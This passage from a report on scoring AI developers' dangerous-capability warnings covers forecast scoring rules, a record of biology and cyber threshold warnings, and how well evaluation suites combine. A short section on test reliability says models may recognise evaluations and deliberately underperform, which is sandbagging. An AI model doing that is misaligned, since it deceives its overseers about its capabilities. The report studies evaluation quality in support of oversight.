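The incentive reverses when early news can only show that the event will not happen. An impatient forecaster asked whether all models will stay below a threshold for two years would report too low a probability, since a crossing settles the question early but safety takes the full two years to confirm. Asking whether any model will cross the threshold does not help, because both versions lead the forecaster to exaggerate the danger. A developer that pays for forecasts can instead pay everyone on the same date, whether or not a crossing has happened. This weakens the incentive, since few people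 work hard for a bonus five years away. Hoga and Lehmann conclude that it is inherently difficult to reward honest forecasts of such events.

### Forecasting the date of a crossing

Someone planning safeguards often wants to know when a crossing will come, and a forecaster can answer with a probability for each date. Let *F*(*s*) be the stated probability that a model crosses by month *s*. A Brier score for every month, added together, gives the continuous ranked probability score. Many forecasts will be censored, meaning that no model has crossed by the time of scoring. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, handle these cases by stopping the sum at a cutoff *c*, which is the same for every forecast:

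score = ∫ (F(s) − crossed by s)² ds, with the integral running from 0 to c

where "crossed by *s*" is 1 if a model has crossed by month *s* and 0 if it has not. A capability that no model has reached by the cutoff simply has a 0 throughout. The scorer does not need to know whether the crossing will come a month later or never. The score is proper for everything the forecast implies about the period up to the cutoff.

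The cutoff also avoids the bias, mentioned earlier, that comes from scoring only the crossings that have happened. Suppose two forecasters each make forecasts for the same ten capabilities, with these probabilities for each one:

| | By 6 months | By 12 | By 18 | By 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecaster | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Alarmist | 40% | 70% | 85% | 90% |

Models then reach one capability in the first six months, two in the next six, two in the next and one in the last, so the first forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. Averaging the Brier scores at the four dates gives:

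| | Six capabilities reached | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecaster | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Alarmist | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The alarmist wins if the scorer leaves out the four capabilities that no model reached, but loses badly if they are included. Taggart and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of 10,000 product failures. When they scored only the failures in the first four months, about a fifth of the total, a forecaster who expected failures too early ranked above an equally informed one who was right. Stopping every case at a common cutoff restored the correct order. They also showed that a score from medical statistics designed for censored cases fails in the same way.

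The method works even if most cases are censored. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that forecast when rivers near Sydney would reach flood level. In more than 80 percent of cases, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven-day forecast period, but the scores still showed that one system was better.

A common cutoff also shortens the wait for results. In January 2027, a scorer can grade the first twelve months of every two-year forecast made in January 2026, including forecasts for capabilities that no model has reached, and then grade the full two years in January 2028. The two grades can rank forecasters differently. With a six-month cutoff in the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late beat a less informed but unbiased one, but lost with a twelve-month cutoff. The scorer should therefore choose the cutoff before seeing any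 results, based on how much time users need. The scorer can also give some months within the cutoff more weight, as long as the weights are fixed beforehand.

Many forecasters state a single date instead of a full set of probabilities. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score can reward honest reporting of the average expected date when cases are censored. Two forecasters may agree on every probability for the next 24 months while one expects the remaining crossings in year three and the other in year thirty. Their average dates differ greatly, but nothing that happens in the first 24 months can show which is right.

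Medians and other percentiles do not have this problem, as long as a forecast beyond the cutoff simply counts as "later". For early warning, the most useful one may be the 10th percentile, the date by which the forecaster sees a one in ten chance of a crossing. A developer that has its safeguards ready by then accepts a 10 percent risk of being late. If the stated date is *x* and the crossing comes at *t*, with *t* set to the cutoff if no crossing has come by then, the penalty is

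0.9 × (x − t) if the crossing comes before x, and 0.1 × (t − x) if it comes later

Suppose the forecaster names month 6 and the cutoff is month 24. The penalty is 2.7 if the crossing comes in month 3, 1.0 if it comes in month 16, and 1.8 if there is no crossing by the cutoff. The penalty per month is nine times as large when the crossing comes before the named month as when it comes after, but a forecaster who named month 1 for every danger would still score poorly.

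### Tiered warnings

Developers usually announce levels and not probabilities. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, offer a score for warnings with several levels. The designer chooses a weight for each level and one cost-loss ratio α for all of them. Each level that a warning wrongly includes costs α times its weight, and each level that it wrongly leaves out costs 1 − α times its weight. (Their own α is one minus the cost-loss ratio.)

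Their example concerns heavy rain, with a ratio of 0.25 and the higher level weighted four times as heavily as the lower. Applied to OpenAI's two thresholds, the same numbers give these penalties:

| | Model reaches neither | Model reaches High only | Model reaches Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Warning of High | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Warning of Critical | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

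A developer minimizes its expected penalty by warning of the highest level that the model has more than a 25 percent chance of reaching. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model reaches only High and a 20 percent chance that it reaches Critical. The chance of reaching at least High is 40 percent, so the developer should warn of High. The expected penalty is then 0.75, compared with 0.90 for no warning and 0.95 for a warning of Critical.

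Forecasters know these penalties before they decide whether to warn, unlike the penalties under annual targets. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims for a hit rate of at least 70 percent and a false alarm ratio of at most 40 percent in its fire weather warnings. Taggart and colleagues point out that a forecaster who is comfortably above the hit rate target near the end of the year, but is missing the false alarm target, would do best to warn only when an event is nearly certain. OpenAI's aim of high precision and high recall would create the same incentive if the company turned it into yearly targets.

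### Retracted warnings

Taggart and colleagues also consider a service that can warn early or at a standard time. In their example, forecasters warn of heavy rain one day ahead, the standard time, if its chance exceeds 25 percent, and may also warn two days ahead. The penalty for retracting an early warning is 15 times the penalty for warning only at the standard time. If *q* is the chance that an early warning will still stand a day later, warning early lowers the expected penalty when *q* is greater than 15 × (1 − *q*), which means above about 94 percent.

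They then looked for the best early threshold in two years of rain forecasts for New South Wales. That threshold was a 35 percent chance of heavy rain for an automated system and 40 percent for forecasts edited by meteorologists, compared with 25 percent at the standard time. The automated system could warn at a lower probability because its forecasts changed less from one day to the next.

This seems to contradict the earlier result that longer lead times justify warning at lower probabilities. In fact the same formula produces both results, and what differs is the cost of being wrong. In the first table of this section, a hit is worth $80 million at twelve months and $50 million at six, and a false alarm costs $10 million at either. The developer should warn above 11 percent at twelve months and above 17 percent at six. Now suppose that withdrawing a false twelve-month warning costs the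 developer a further *R* million in lost trust. The threshold at twelve months becomes

(10 + R) / (90 + R)

If *R* is $6 million, the threshold a year ahead is also 17 percent. If *R* is larger, the developer should demand more confidence a year ahead than six months ahead. At $150 million, the year-ahead threshold is 67 percent.

The right threshold therefore depends on who receives the warning. Withdrawing an internal alert does little harm if it led a developer to hire two engineers, so a weak signal a year ahead is enough. Withdrawing a public announcement does more harm if hospitals have replaced equipment because of it, so the announcement needs stronger evidence. Publishing a probability may reduce the harm of a withdrawal, because a forecast of 20 percent does not imply that the event will happen. Taggart and colleagues cite a 2015 study by LeClerc and Joslyn, which suggests that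 false alarms reduce trust in forecasts but well-explained probabilities raise it by more.

A scorer should use the retraction penalty to set the early threshold, as Taggart and colleagues do, rather than add it to each forecaster's score. In the table for tiered warnings, a false warning of High carries a penalty of 0.25. If the penalty for withdrawing it were larger, a developer that learned its warning was wrong would score better by leaving it in force.

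### Penalties for changing a forecast

Users also lose time and money when a forecast keeps changing, even if no one formally retracts anything. Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose a score that adds a penalty for revisions:

total score = accuracy penalty + λ × size of revisions

The constant λ sets the weight given to stability, and further weights let a scorer emphasise the horizons at which people make decisions. A statistical model trained with this score on 414 hourly data series produced forecasts of the same moment that varied 15.8 percent less than those of a conventionally trained model. Its squared error was 3.9 percent higher for forecasts one hour ahead but about 6 percent lower for those nine to twelve hours ahead.

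That is a good result for training a model, but the same penalty would discourage human forecasters from sounding an alarm. For a yes-or-no event, the accuracy penalty is the Brier score and the size of a revision is the squared change in probability. A forecaster who last reported *x*₀ and now believes *p* gets the best expected score in the current round by reporting

x = (p + λx₀) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the last forecast was 10 percent, new test results raise the forecaster's belief to 70 percent, and λ is 0.5. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 50 percent instead of 70. The score is therefore improper, and it delays the warning exactly when a large change in the forecast is justified.

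Some other measures are fairer to a warning that builds gradually. The Flip-Flop Index, which Ma and colleagues review, adds up the sizes of all the changes in a series of forecasts, subtracts the difference between the highest and lowest, and divides the result by the length of the series. A forecast that rises from 10 to 30 to 50 to 70 percent scores zero because it never reverses. One that goes from 10 to 70, back to 10 and up to 70 again changes by a total of 180 points over a range of 60, which leaves 120 points before the division. Even this index works better when reported separately than as part of a forecaster's score, because honest forecasts sometimes have to reverse. Ma and colleagues also cite research on weather forecasts that found only a weak link between jumpiness and error.

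Probability theory gives another check, based on how much forecasts change over time. If forecasts are honest and use all the evidence, the squares of their successive changes, including the last jump to 0 or 100 percent, add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast. For forecasts that start at 20 percent, the average should be 0.16. A much higher average over many forecasts means the forecaster overreacts to news, while a much lower one suggests the early forecasts were not well calibrated.

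### Timed scores in medicine and anomaly detection

Other fields already score alarms by their timing. In the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, researchers competed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from hospital records. Their programs decided every hour whether to raise an alarm. For a patient who develops sepsis at hour 0, the score at hour *t*, from six hours before onset to three hours after, is

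alarm: (3 − t) / 9, silence: −2 × (t + 6) / 9

Credit for an alarm rises from 0 at twelve hours before sepsis onset to 1 at six hours before, then falls to 0 at three hours after. An alarm much more than twelve hours early loses 0.05, the same penalty as an hour of false alarm for a patient who never develops sepsis.

Very early alarms get no credit, so a program cannot raise its score by predicting sepsis for everyone days in advance. But the penalty for a false alarm is so small that a program scores best by raising an alarm whenever the chance of onset six hours later is above about 5 percent. This follows the scoring rule honestly, though whether it is good for patients depends on whether nurses keep responding when most alarms are false.

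The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark tests programs that look for unusual events in streams of data, such as a failing machine. It places a window around each event and scores the first alarm inside it by

2 / (1 + exp(5y)) − 1

where *y* runs from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end. An alarm at the start earns 0.99, one at the centre, where the event is, earns 0.85, and one at the end earns nothing. A missed event costs 1, and under the standard settings a false alarm costs at most 0.11.

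This score can be gamed because an alarm can land in a window by luck. The windows cover about a tenth of the data, so a single alarm at a random moment has a 10 percent chance of landing in one. An alarm inside a window gains about 0.73 points on average and avoids the 1-point penalty for a miss, while an alarm outside loses 0.11 points. The expected value of a random alarm is therefore about +0.07, so a program that guesses at random can beat one that stays silent. Raising the penalty for a false alarm to 0.2 would make the expected value negative. Designers of a similar score for AI warnings can check for this problem by calculating what a developer would score by issuing warnings on random dates.

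## How far ahead evaluations have warned so far

No organisation keeps an official record of AI capability warnings and what followed them, so the table below is compiled from what three developers have published. It counts a capability level as reached on the day the developer announced this or began treating the level as reached. The level was usually reached earlier, so most of these lead times are upper limits.

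| Danger threshold | First specific public warning | Declared reached | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third safety level (biology) | February 24, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI, High in biology | February 25, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | Under 5 months |
| OpenAI, High in cyber security | December 10, 2025 | February 5, 2026 | 2 months |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber security | August 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | Negative, since the model already existed |
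| Google, critical level in cyber security | May 9, 2025 | Not by July 2026 | Over 14 months if a crossing followed |
| Google, critical level in biology | August 2025 | Google later ruled it out | None (false alarm) |

### Two biology warnings in one week

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote that there was a substantial probability its next model would need its third level of safeguards. Those safeguards are meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the second. The February warning is the easiest in the table to score because Anthropic specified both the threshold and the model.

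The crossing is harder to score because Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had the ability. Its *System card* covers trials of whether the model helped people acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and tests of evading DNA order screening. The company concluded from these only that it could not rule out the third level, so the "hit" may have been a false alarm.

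OpenAI gave a similar warning the day after Anthropic's, when it published safety results for deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources. The company wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross the High threshold in the near future. It repeated the warning in June. In July it began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High, again without definitive evidence, so anyone who first heard the warning in June had one month's notice.

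In both cases, the company that gave the warning also decided whether it had come true. A developer that has predicted its model will cross a threshold, and has built the safeguards, has little reason to argue afterwards that the model falls below it. This is good for safety, but it means the developer's own judgment is part of why the warning counts as correct. Scores would be more meaningful if an outside body decided when a model had crossed a threshold.

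Laboratory trials could settle some of the doubt. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) draws on preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who had AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Google lists the trial among several results that showed no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would help low- or medium-resourced attackers in key stages of the report's scenarios. Google's threshold differs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but the trial is a reason to doubt that models of mid-2025 had crossed any of them.

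### Google's alert in cyber security

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025). In the first version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon. In the May 9 version, about six weeks after the model's release, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the critical level for help with high-impact cyber attacks. It added that models might reach the level itself "in the foreseeable future".

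Google gave no date or probability, but it announced a response plan to test models more often and speed up work on safeguards.

The main test was a set of challenges. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the four skills they measure: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and operational security, which includes avoiding detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, but it solved none of 13 new, harder ones from start to finish. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

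Google DeepMind made the same judgment in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February. Because of the earlier alerts, it ran extra cyber tests on two later models and found both below the critical level. It reported these results in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) in July.

The number of false alarms depends on when a warning expires. If each alert covers only the time until the next risk assessment, as Google's definition implies, then the alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its Deep Think version, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were four false alarms, because the next assessment found no threshold crossing each time. If the first alert instead stayed in force throughout, there was one warning, which was still unresolved after 14 months.

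The next candidate for a crossing is Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first gave the model to a group of trusted cyber defenders, without the usual guardrails, and told them and the press that it had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Dragan and Popa (2026) published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on October 13. If Argon is the model that crossed, the May 2025 warning came nearly 17 months before the announcement and just over 17 months before the safety post. A developer may also restrict the release of a model below the threshold, so the restricted release doesn't prove that Argon crossed it.

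The July result also does little to date a crossing. It concerned a Flash model, which Google considered less capable overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gives no information about stronger models Google may already have had in training. What counts as a crossing has also changed, because in September 2025 Google redefined its critical levels, including the one the May 2025 alert referred to. Flynn and colleagues describe the change as sharpening the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

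### A biology alert that Google withdrew

In May 2025 Google also said it was confident that models developed before its next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach any critical level, except the one for cyber.

Less than three months later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning. The Decoder reported that exceptional differences from earlier models had triggered a full safety review, and that Deep Think might have reached the alert threshold for biological and similar weapons. Google published the review in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. It later disclosed that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had also reached the critical level, but that further analysis had convinced it that the model had not.

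The all-clear was therefore only narrowly correct. If the further analysis had produced the opposite result, one model would have reached the alert and danger thresholds at the same time, giving a lead time of zero.

In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the biology alert threshold. The model did significantly better than earlier ones on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory biology, with a notable gain over Deep Think on the cloning questions. Its score on a virology test had not changed significantly. The alert seems to have disappeared mainly because Google changed the definition of the threshold. The old definition was about helping a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The new one requires additional expected harm "at severe scale" in particular scenarios. Google considers this closer to real-world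 harm, and it may well be a better threshold, but nobody can use the Gemini 3 Pro results to check the alert for Deep Think. A developer that changes a threshold should also score new models against the old one for at least a year.

Google kept its biology safeguards in place despite the change, so the false alarm probably led to some refused questions for users and some extra engineering work for Google.

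### OpenAI's two cyber levels and AISI's networks

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Two months later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. The warning was useful but easy to get right, because it covered every future model and had no end date.

The Critical level is the clearest failure in the record. The first specific public notice appears to be OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, so the case is either a miss or a warning that came some days late. Counting February's High rating as six months' notice would be generous, even though Critical is the next level up. OpenAI treats High as a warning of Critical only for AI research, and a rating with no forecast attached would count as a warning however many years later Critical arrived.

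AISI's tests on simulated company networks offer a check that does not depend on a developer's declaration. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network. On December 1 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The tests had no active defenders, the models ran without their safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with the same network would therefore be harder to attack.

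The two reports are eight months apart, but OpenAI was already testing Astra in early August, so models may have gone from the small network to the hardest one in about four months. The success rate on the hardest network went from zero to 100 percent within a few months, so anyone who watched only that rate had no warning. The number of steps completed would probably have been more informative. The small network could have served as an alert threshold, but only if someone had stated in advance how soon afterward models were likely to succeed on the harder one.

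### Forecasts made in advance and scored since

The warnings above cannot receive a Brier score because none includes a probability. A few published forecasts are precise enough to check against later results.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, winter 2024–25 | AI matches a top team of virologists after 2030 | April 2025 | At least five years too late |
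| Pimpale and colleagues, best scaffolding | 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 | April 2026 | About a month too early |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple scaffolding | 54% at the start of 2026 | About 74% | 20 points too low |
| METR's long-run trend, to August 2025 | Time horizon of 102 minutes | 138 minutes | 0.4 doublings too low |
| METR's long-run trend, to November 2025 | Time horizon of 146 minutes | 289 minutes | 1 doubling too low |

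The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 46 experts, along with 22 forecasters with strong records, when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most said after 2030. Within months of the survey, tests showed that OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team.

Some of this error came from misjudging what models could already do, because nobody had yet published their scores on the test. The experts had to guess the current scores as well as how fast they would improve. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had biology test results, warned that same winter that their models were months from reaching the companies' thresholds. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were predicting different events (answering virology questions is easier than helping a novice build a weapon) and the developers also knew what they were training next. Even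 so, this is the best evidence in the record that evaluations add to what experts can tell without them.

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of SWE-bench Verified scores with the best scaffolding, the software around a model, was off by only about a month. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview the following April. Models with simple scaffolding did much better than forecast. Newer models need less help from scaffolding, which a trend fitted to older models would not show.

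METR published its trend in March 2025, when the best model could complete tasks of about an hour half the time. This task length, called the time horizon, had doubled roughly every seven months over the previous six years. Extending that rate gives the predictions in the table, shown for comparison with METR's measurements of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The error was more than twice as large about nine months ahead as it was about five months ahead, and both times progress was faster than predicted. When it published the trend, METR also noted that a doubling every four months fitted the most recent models better. That rate would have predicted 153 and 285 minutes, close to both measurements.

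Two points are too few to show how error grows with the horizon. The second measurement is also very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from under two hours to more than 20 hours, which includes the slower trend's prediction of 146 minutes.

Four of the five forecasts underestimated the speed of progress, and one slightly overestimated it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) claims more generally that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes a similar pattern for more distant events, with surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all shifting towards earlier dates. In the largest survey, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous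 survey.

Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecasts, so repeated shifts toward earlier dates suggest that the original forecasts were too late. This evidence is weak, though, because question wording alone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. None of these distant forecasts has resolved, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

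If capabilities do tend to arrive earlier than forecast, a developer should add a margin for that error. But a forecaster who halved the time to every predicted date would be assuming that future forecasts will be wrong in the same way as past ones, but AI progress could slow down.

### Whether the tests can be trusted

Every date in the record depends on tests that have weaknesses, one of which is that models outgrow them. Within about eight months, models went from solving one-third of Google's hard cyber challenges to solving nearly all of them, so the set could hardly measure further progress. The replacement set was so difficult that Gemini 3 Pro solved none of it. A model could improve substantially between those two results without either set showing it. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that test material from widely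 used evaluations has leaked into models' training data.

Small test sets also make it hard to detect small changes. When Google retested Gemini 2.5 Pro after an update in May 2025, the new version solved 13 of 28 medium challenges, up from 11, and 5 of 8 easy ones, down from 6. Chance could easily explain both differences.

Developers also do not always test the exact model they release. Google ran its full biology tests on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited tests on the final one, because general benchmarks showed no material change. For its Flash models, it relied on the assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro in every area except cyber security. This saves effort and is often reasonable, but it assumes that general benchmarks would reveal a change in a dangerous skill.

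Models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. AISI found that newer Claude models more often stated that they were being tested, though this does not show that they underperformed on purpose. The biology assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a part on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

METR raised a related doubt in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Although the review covered misalignment rather than thresholds in biology or cyber security, a developer whose safety case relies on limited capability needs capability tests that work.

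These weaknesses bias the record in the developers' favour. If a model crossed a threshold in 2025 and no test showed it, the table has no row for that crossing, and a scorer would count the developer's silence as correct. The true share of crossings that came with a warning may therefore be lower than the published cases suggest.

### What a handful of crossings can prove

The table contains four declared crossings. Developers warned of three in advance and missed Astra's. If Argon crossed Google's cyber level, developers warned of four out of five crossings, a hit rate of 80 percent.

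A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. The exact binomial method finds the lowest rate at which a result this good or better would still occur 2.5 percent of the time, and the highest rate at which a result this poor or worse would. For four of five, the lower limit *p* solves

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

which gives 28 percent. The upper limit solves 1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025 and is 99 percent. The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows.

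| Crossings warned of | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |

A set of tests that catches only 40 percent of crossings would catch at least four of five about 9 percent of the time, while a set that catches 95 percent would miss at least one of five about 23 percent of the time. We cannot use the record to distinguish these two sets with any confidence.

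Comparing developers is even harder. Suppose one warned of four crossings in five and another of two in five. If both were equally good, the six successful warnings would still be split at least that unevenly 52 percent of the time. A government that rewarded the first developer for this record could easily be rewarding luck.

The interval also assumes independent cases, but these cases are not independent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology warnings count for little more than one case, because the companies issued them a day apart, about models of similar ability trained on similar data. If progress had stalled that spring, both warnings would probably have been wrong.

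False alarms are also poorly measured. If Google's four cyber alerts up to February 2026 were all false and independent, the 95 percent interval for its false alarm ratio would run from 40 to 100 percent. But all four came from one series of models and mostly from one set of tests, so the real uncertainty is wider.

There are too few lead times to average. For the crossings that evaluations warned of, they were two, three and nearly five months, plus about 17 months if Argon is included. The three shorter ones would have given a developer enough time to finish filters already in progress, but not to rebuild its security against theft. Only Google's warning came early enough for that, and it was also the vaguest about when the danger would come.

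### Lesser events as stand-ins

Scorers would have more outcomes if they counted milder milestones as well as crossings. For example, they could use the dates on which models first solved each of Google's hard cyber challenges, completed each step in AISI's networks, and reached each alert threshold. A forecaster who predicted all of these could have dozens of outcomes within a year.

How much we can learn about severe dangers from milder events depends on how heavily we discount the milder ones, and somebody has to choose that discount. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer warned of 60 out of 75 milder events and four out of five severe ones. If a milder event counts as much as a severe one, the developer has 64 hits in 80, and the interval for its hit rate is about 70 to 88 percent. If 15 milder events count as one severe one, they add only four hits and a miss, which makes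 eight hits in ten and an interval of 44 to 97 percent. The hit rate is 80 percent either way, so nearly all the apparent precision comes from the choice of discount.

There are two reasons to set the discount high. Between May and November 2025, Google's models solved seven more of the 12 hard challenges without reaching the critical level, so progress on the milder events gave little indication of how near the severe one was. Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold also requires judgments about attackers and harm that aren't needed to tell whether it has solved a challenge.

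A scorer can test part of the assumption by grouping the milder events by difficulty. If the hit rate is about the same for easy, medium and hard events, it will more plausibly hold for severe ones. If it falls from 90 to 80 to 60 percent, the scorer should expect worse than 60 percent for a severe danger, and a single average would hide the decline. The trend could also go the other way, as it did with lead times for the most destructive tornadoes.

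Milder events are more useful for comparing testing methods than for certifying a developer. If one method warns earlier than another across 50 milestones and a dozen models, that is a good reason to prefer it, even though the hit rate for severe dangers remains unknown.

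## Scoring a whole suite of evaluations

Developers usually act on several tests together, and the rule for combining the results into one alarm can matter more than the quality of any one test.

### Rules for combining tests

Suppose a suite has three tests for the same danger threshold. Each has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and the tests make their mistakes independently. If any one of them can raise the alarm, the suite misses a crossing only when all three tests miss it, and it avoids a false alarm only when all three do:

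H = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.94

F = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.27

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives these formulas, and others for stricter rules, for doctors who give one patient several tests. The next table applies them to the three invented tests, with a base rate of 10 percent.

| Alarm when | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarm ratio | *V* at α = 0.02 | *V* at α = 0.1 | *V* at α = 0.5 |
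|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, used alone, is positive | 60% | 10% | 60% | −1.28 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Any of the three is positive | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0.38 | 0.67 | −1.50 |
| At least two are positive | 65% | 3% | 28% | −0.94 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| All three are positive | 22% | 0.1% | 4% | −3.27 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

A user should act on any positive test if protection is a small burden, and wait for two positive tests if it is a large one. Waiting for two also does better on both rates than relying on a single test.

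The rule also affects lead time. If the three tests turn positive 12, 7 and 2 months before a crossing, the suite gives 12 months' notice under the "any" rule, 7 months if it needs two positives and 2 months if it needs all three.

When the tests differ in quality, the best rule for combining them may treat them differently. Böttcher and colleagues consider three antigen tests for Covid-19, one of which produced almost no false positives. One of the best rules counts a patient as infected if that test is positive or if both of the others are. Using their median figures and assuming the tests are independent, this rule detects about 85 percent of infections, compared with 69 percent for the test with few false positives alone. An AI developer could similarly raise the alarm if a model breaks into a hardened network or if its results on two sets of written questions both indicate danger.

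Developers can also run tests in sequence. OpenAI's leaders may ask for laboratory trials after a model scores highly on automated tests, so that a warning in effect requires both to be positive. Suppose the automated tests have a hit rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 30 percent, and the trial has rates of 80 and 5 percent. Together they have a hit rate of 76 percent and a false alarm rate of 1.5 percent, and the developer needs the expensive trial in only 37 percent of cases. However, a three-month trial would delay every warning by three months.

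### When tests miss the same crossings

Adding tests helps much less if they tend to fail together. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that detected 90 percent of cancers. Using the test twice would detect 99 percent if the two tests made mistakes independently, but 94.5 percent if their results had a correlation of 0.5. In the patient records, the repeat found no cancer that the first test had missed, but it gave false alarms to another 37 in every 1,000 people without cancer. Only ten patients had cancer, so the result for detection is very uncertain.

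The three invented AI tests can show the same effect. Suppose that they act as one test in some share of cases and are independent in the rest. Any positive test raises the alarm.

| How often the three results coincide | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *H* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, except by chance | 94% | 27% | 0.67 |
| In half of all cases | 77% | 19% | 0.58 |
| In half of crossings, but never in non-crossings | 77% | 27% | 0.50 |
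| In 80 percent of crossings, but never in non-crossings | 67% | 27% | 0.40 |

In the last row, the three tests together score worse than one test alone, which scores 0.50. This could easily happen in practice, because a low cap on tokens can make every test miss the same ability, while false alarms have separate causes, such as leaked answers to one of the tests. A scorer who does not know how the tests depend on each other can still set limits on the suite's hit rate and false alarm rate, which for these three tests are 60 to 100 percent and 10 to 30 percent.

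Scores on public AI benchmarks are strongly correlated. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks, across the 96 model configurations scored on all of them. A single component accounted for 79 percent of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used five benchmarks and 19 models, the figure was 90 percent.

These figures do not show that the tests share mistakes. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores would rise together even on perfect tests of unrelated skills. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5 percent to about 60 percent. To find shared mistakes, a scorer has to check whether the tests missed the same crossings and, separately, whether they gave false alarms in the same cases.

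### Credit for a single test

A scorer can measure what one test contributes by removing it and scoring the rest of the suite again. The user should be free to change the alarm rule after the removal, since the old rule may no longer be the best. The next table shows the results for the three independent tests. A suite has a value of zero if the user would do better to ignore it.

| α | Best rule with three tests | *V* | Best rule with two tests | *V* | Credit for the third test |
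|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Any positive | 0.381 | Ignore them and always protect | 0 | 0.381 |
| 0.1 | Any positive | 0.665 | Any positive | 0.650 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | Two positive | 0.396 | Both positive | 0.270 | 0.126 |

The third test adds almost nothing for the user with a ratio of 0.1, although it would be worth 0.50 as the only test. For the user with a ratio of 0.02, the suite is worth following only if it includes the third test.

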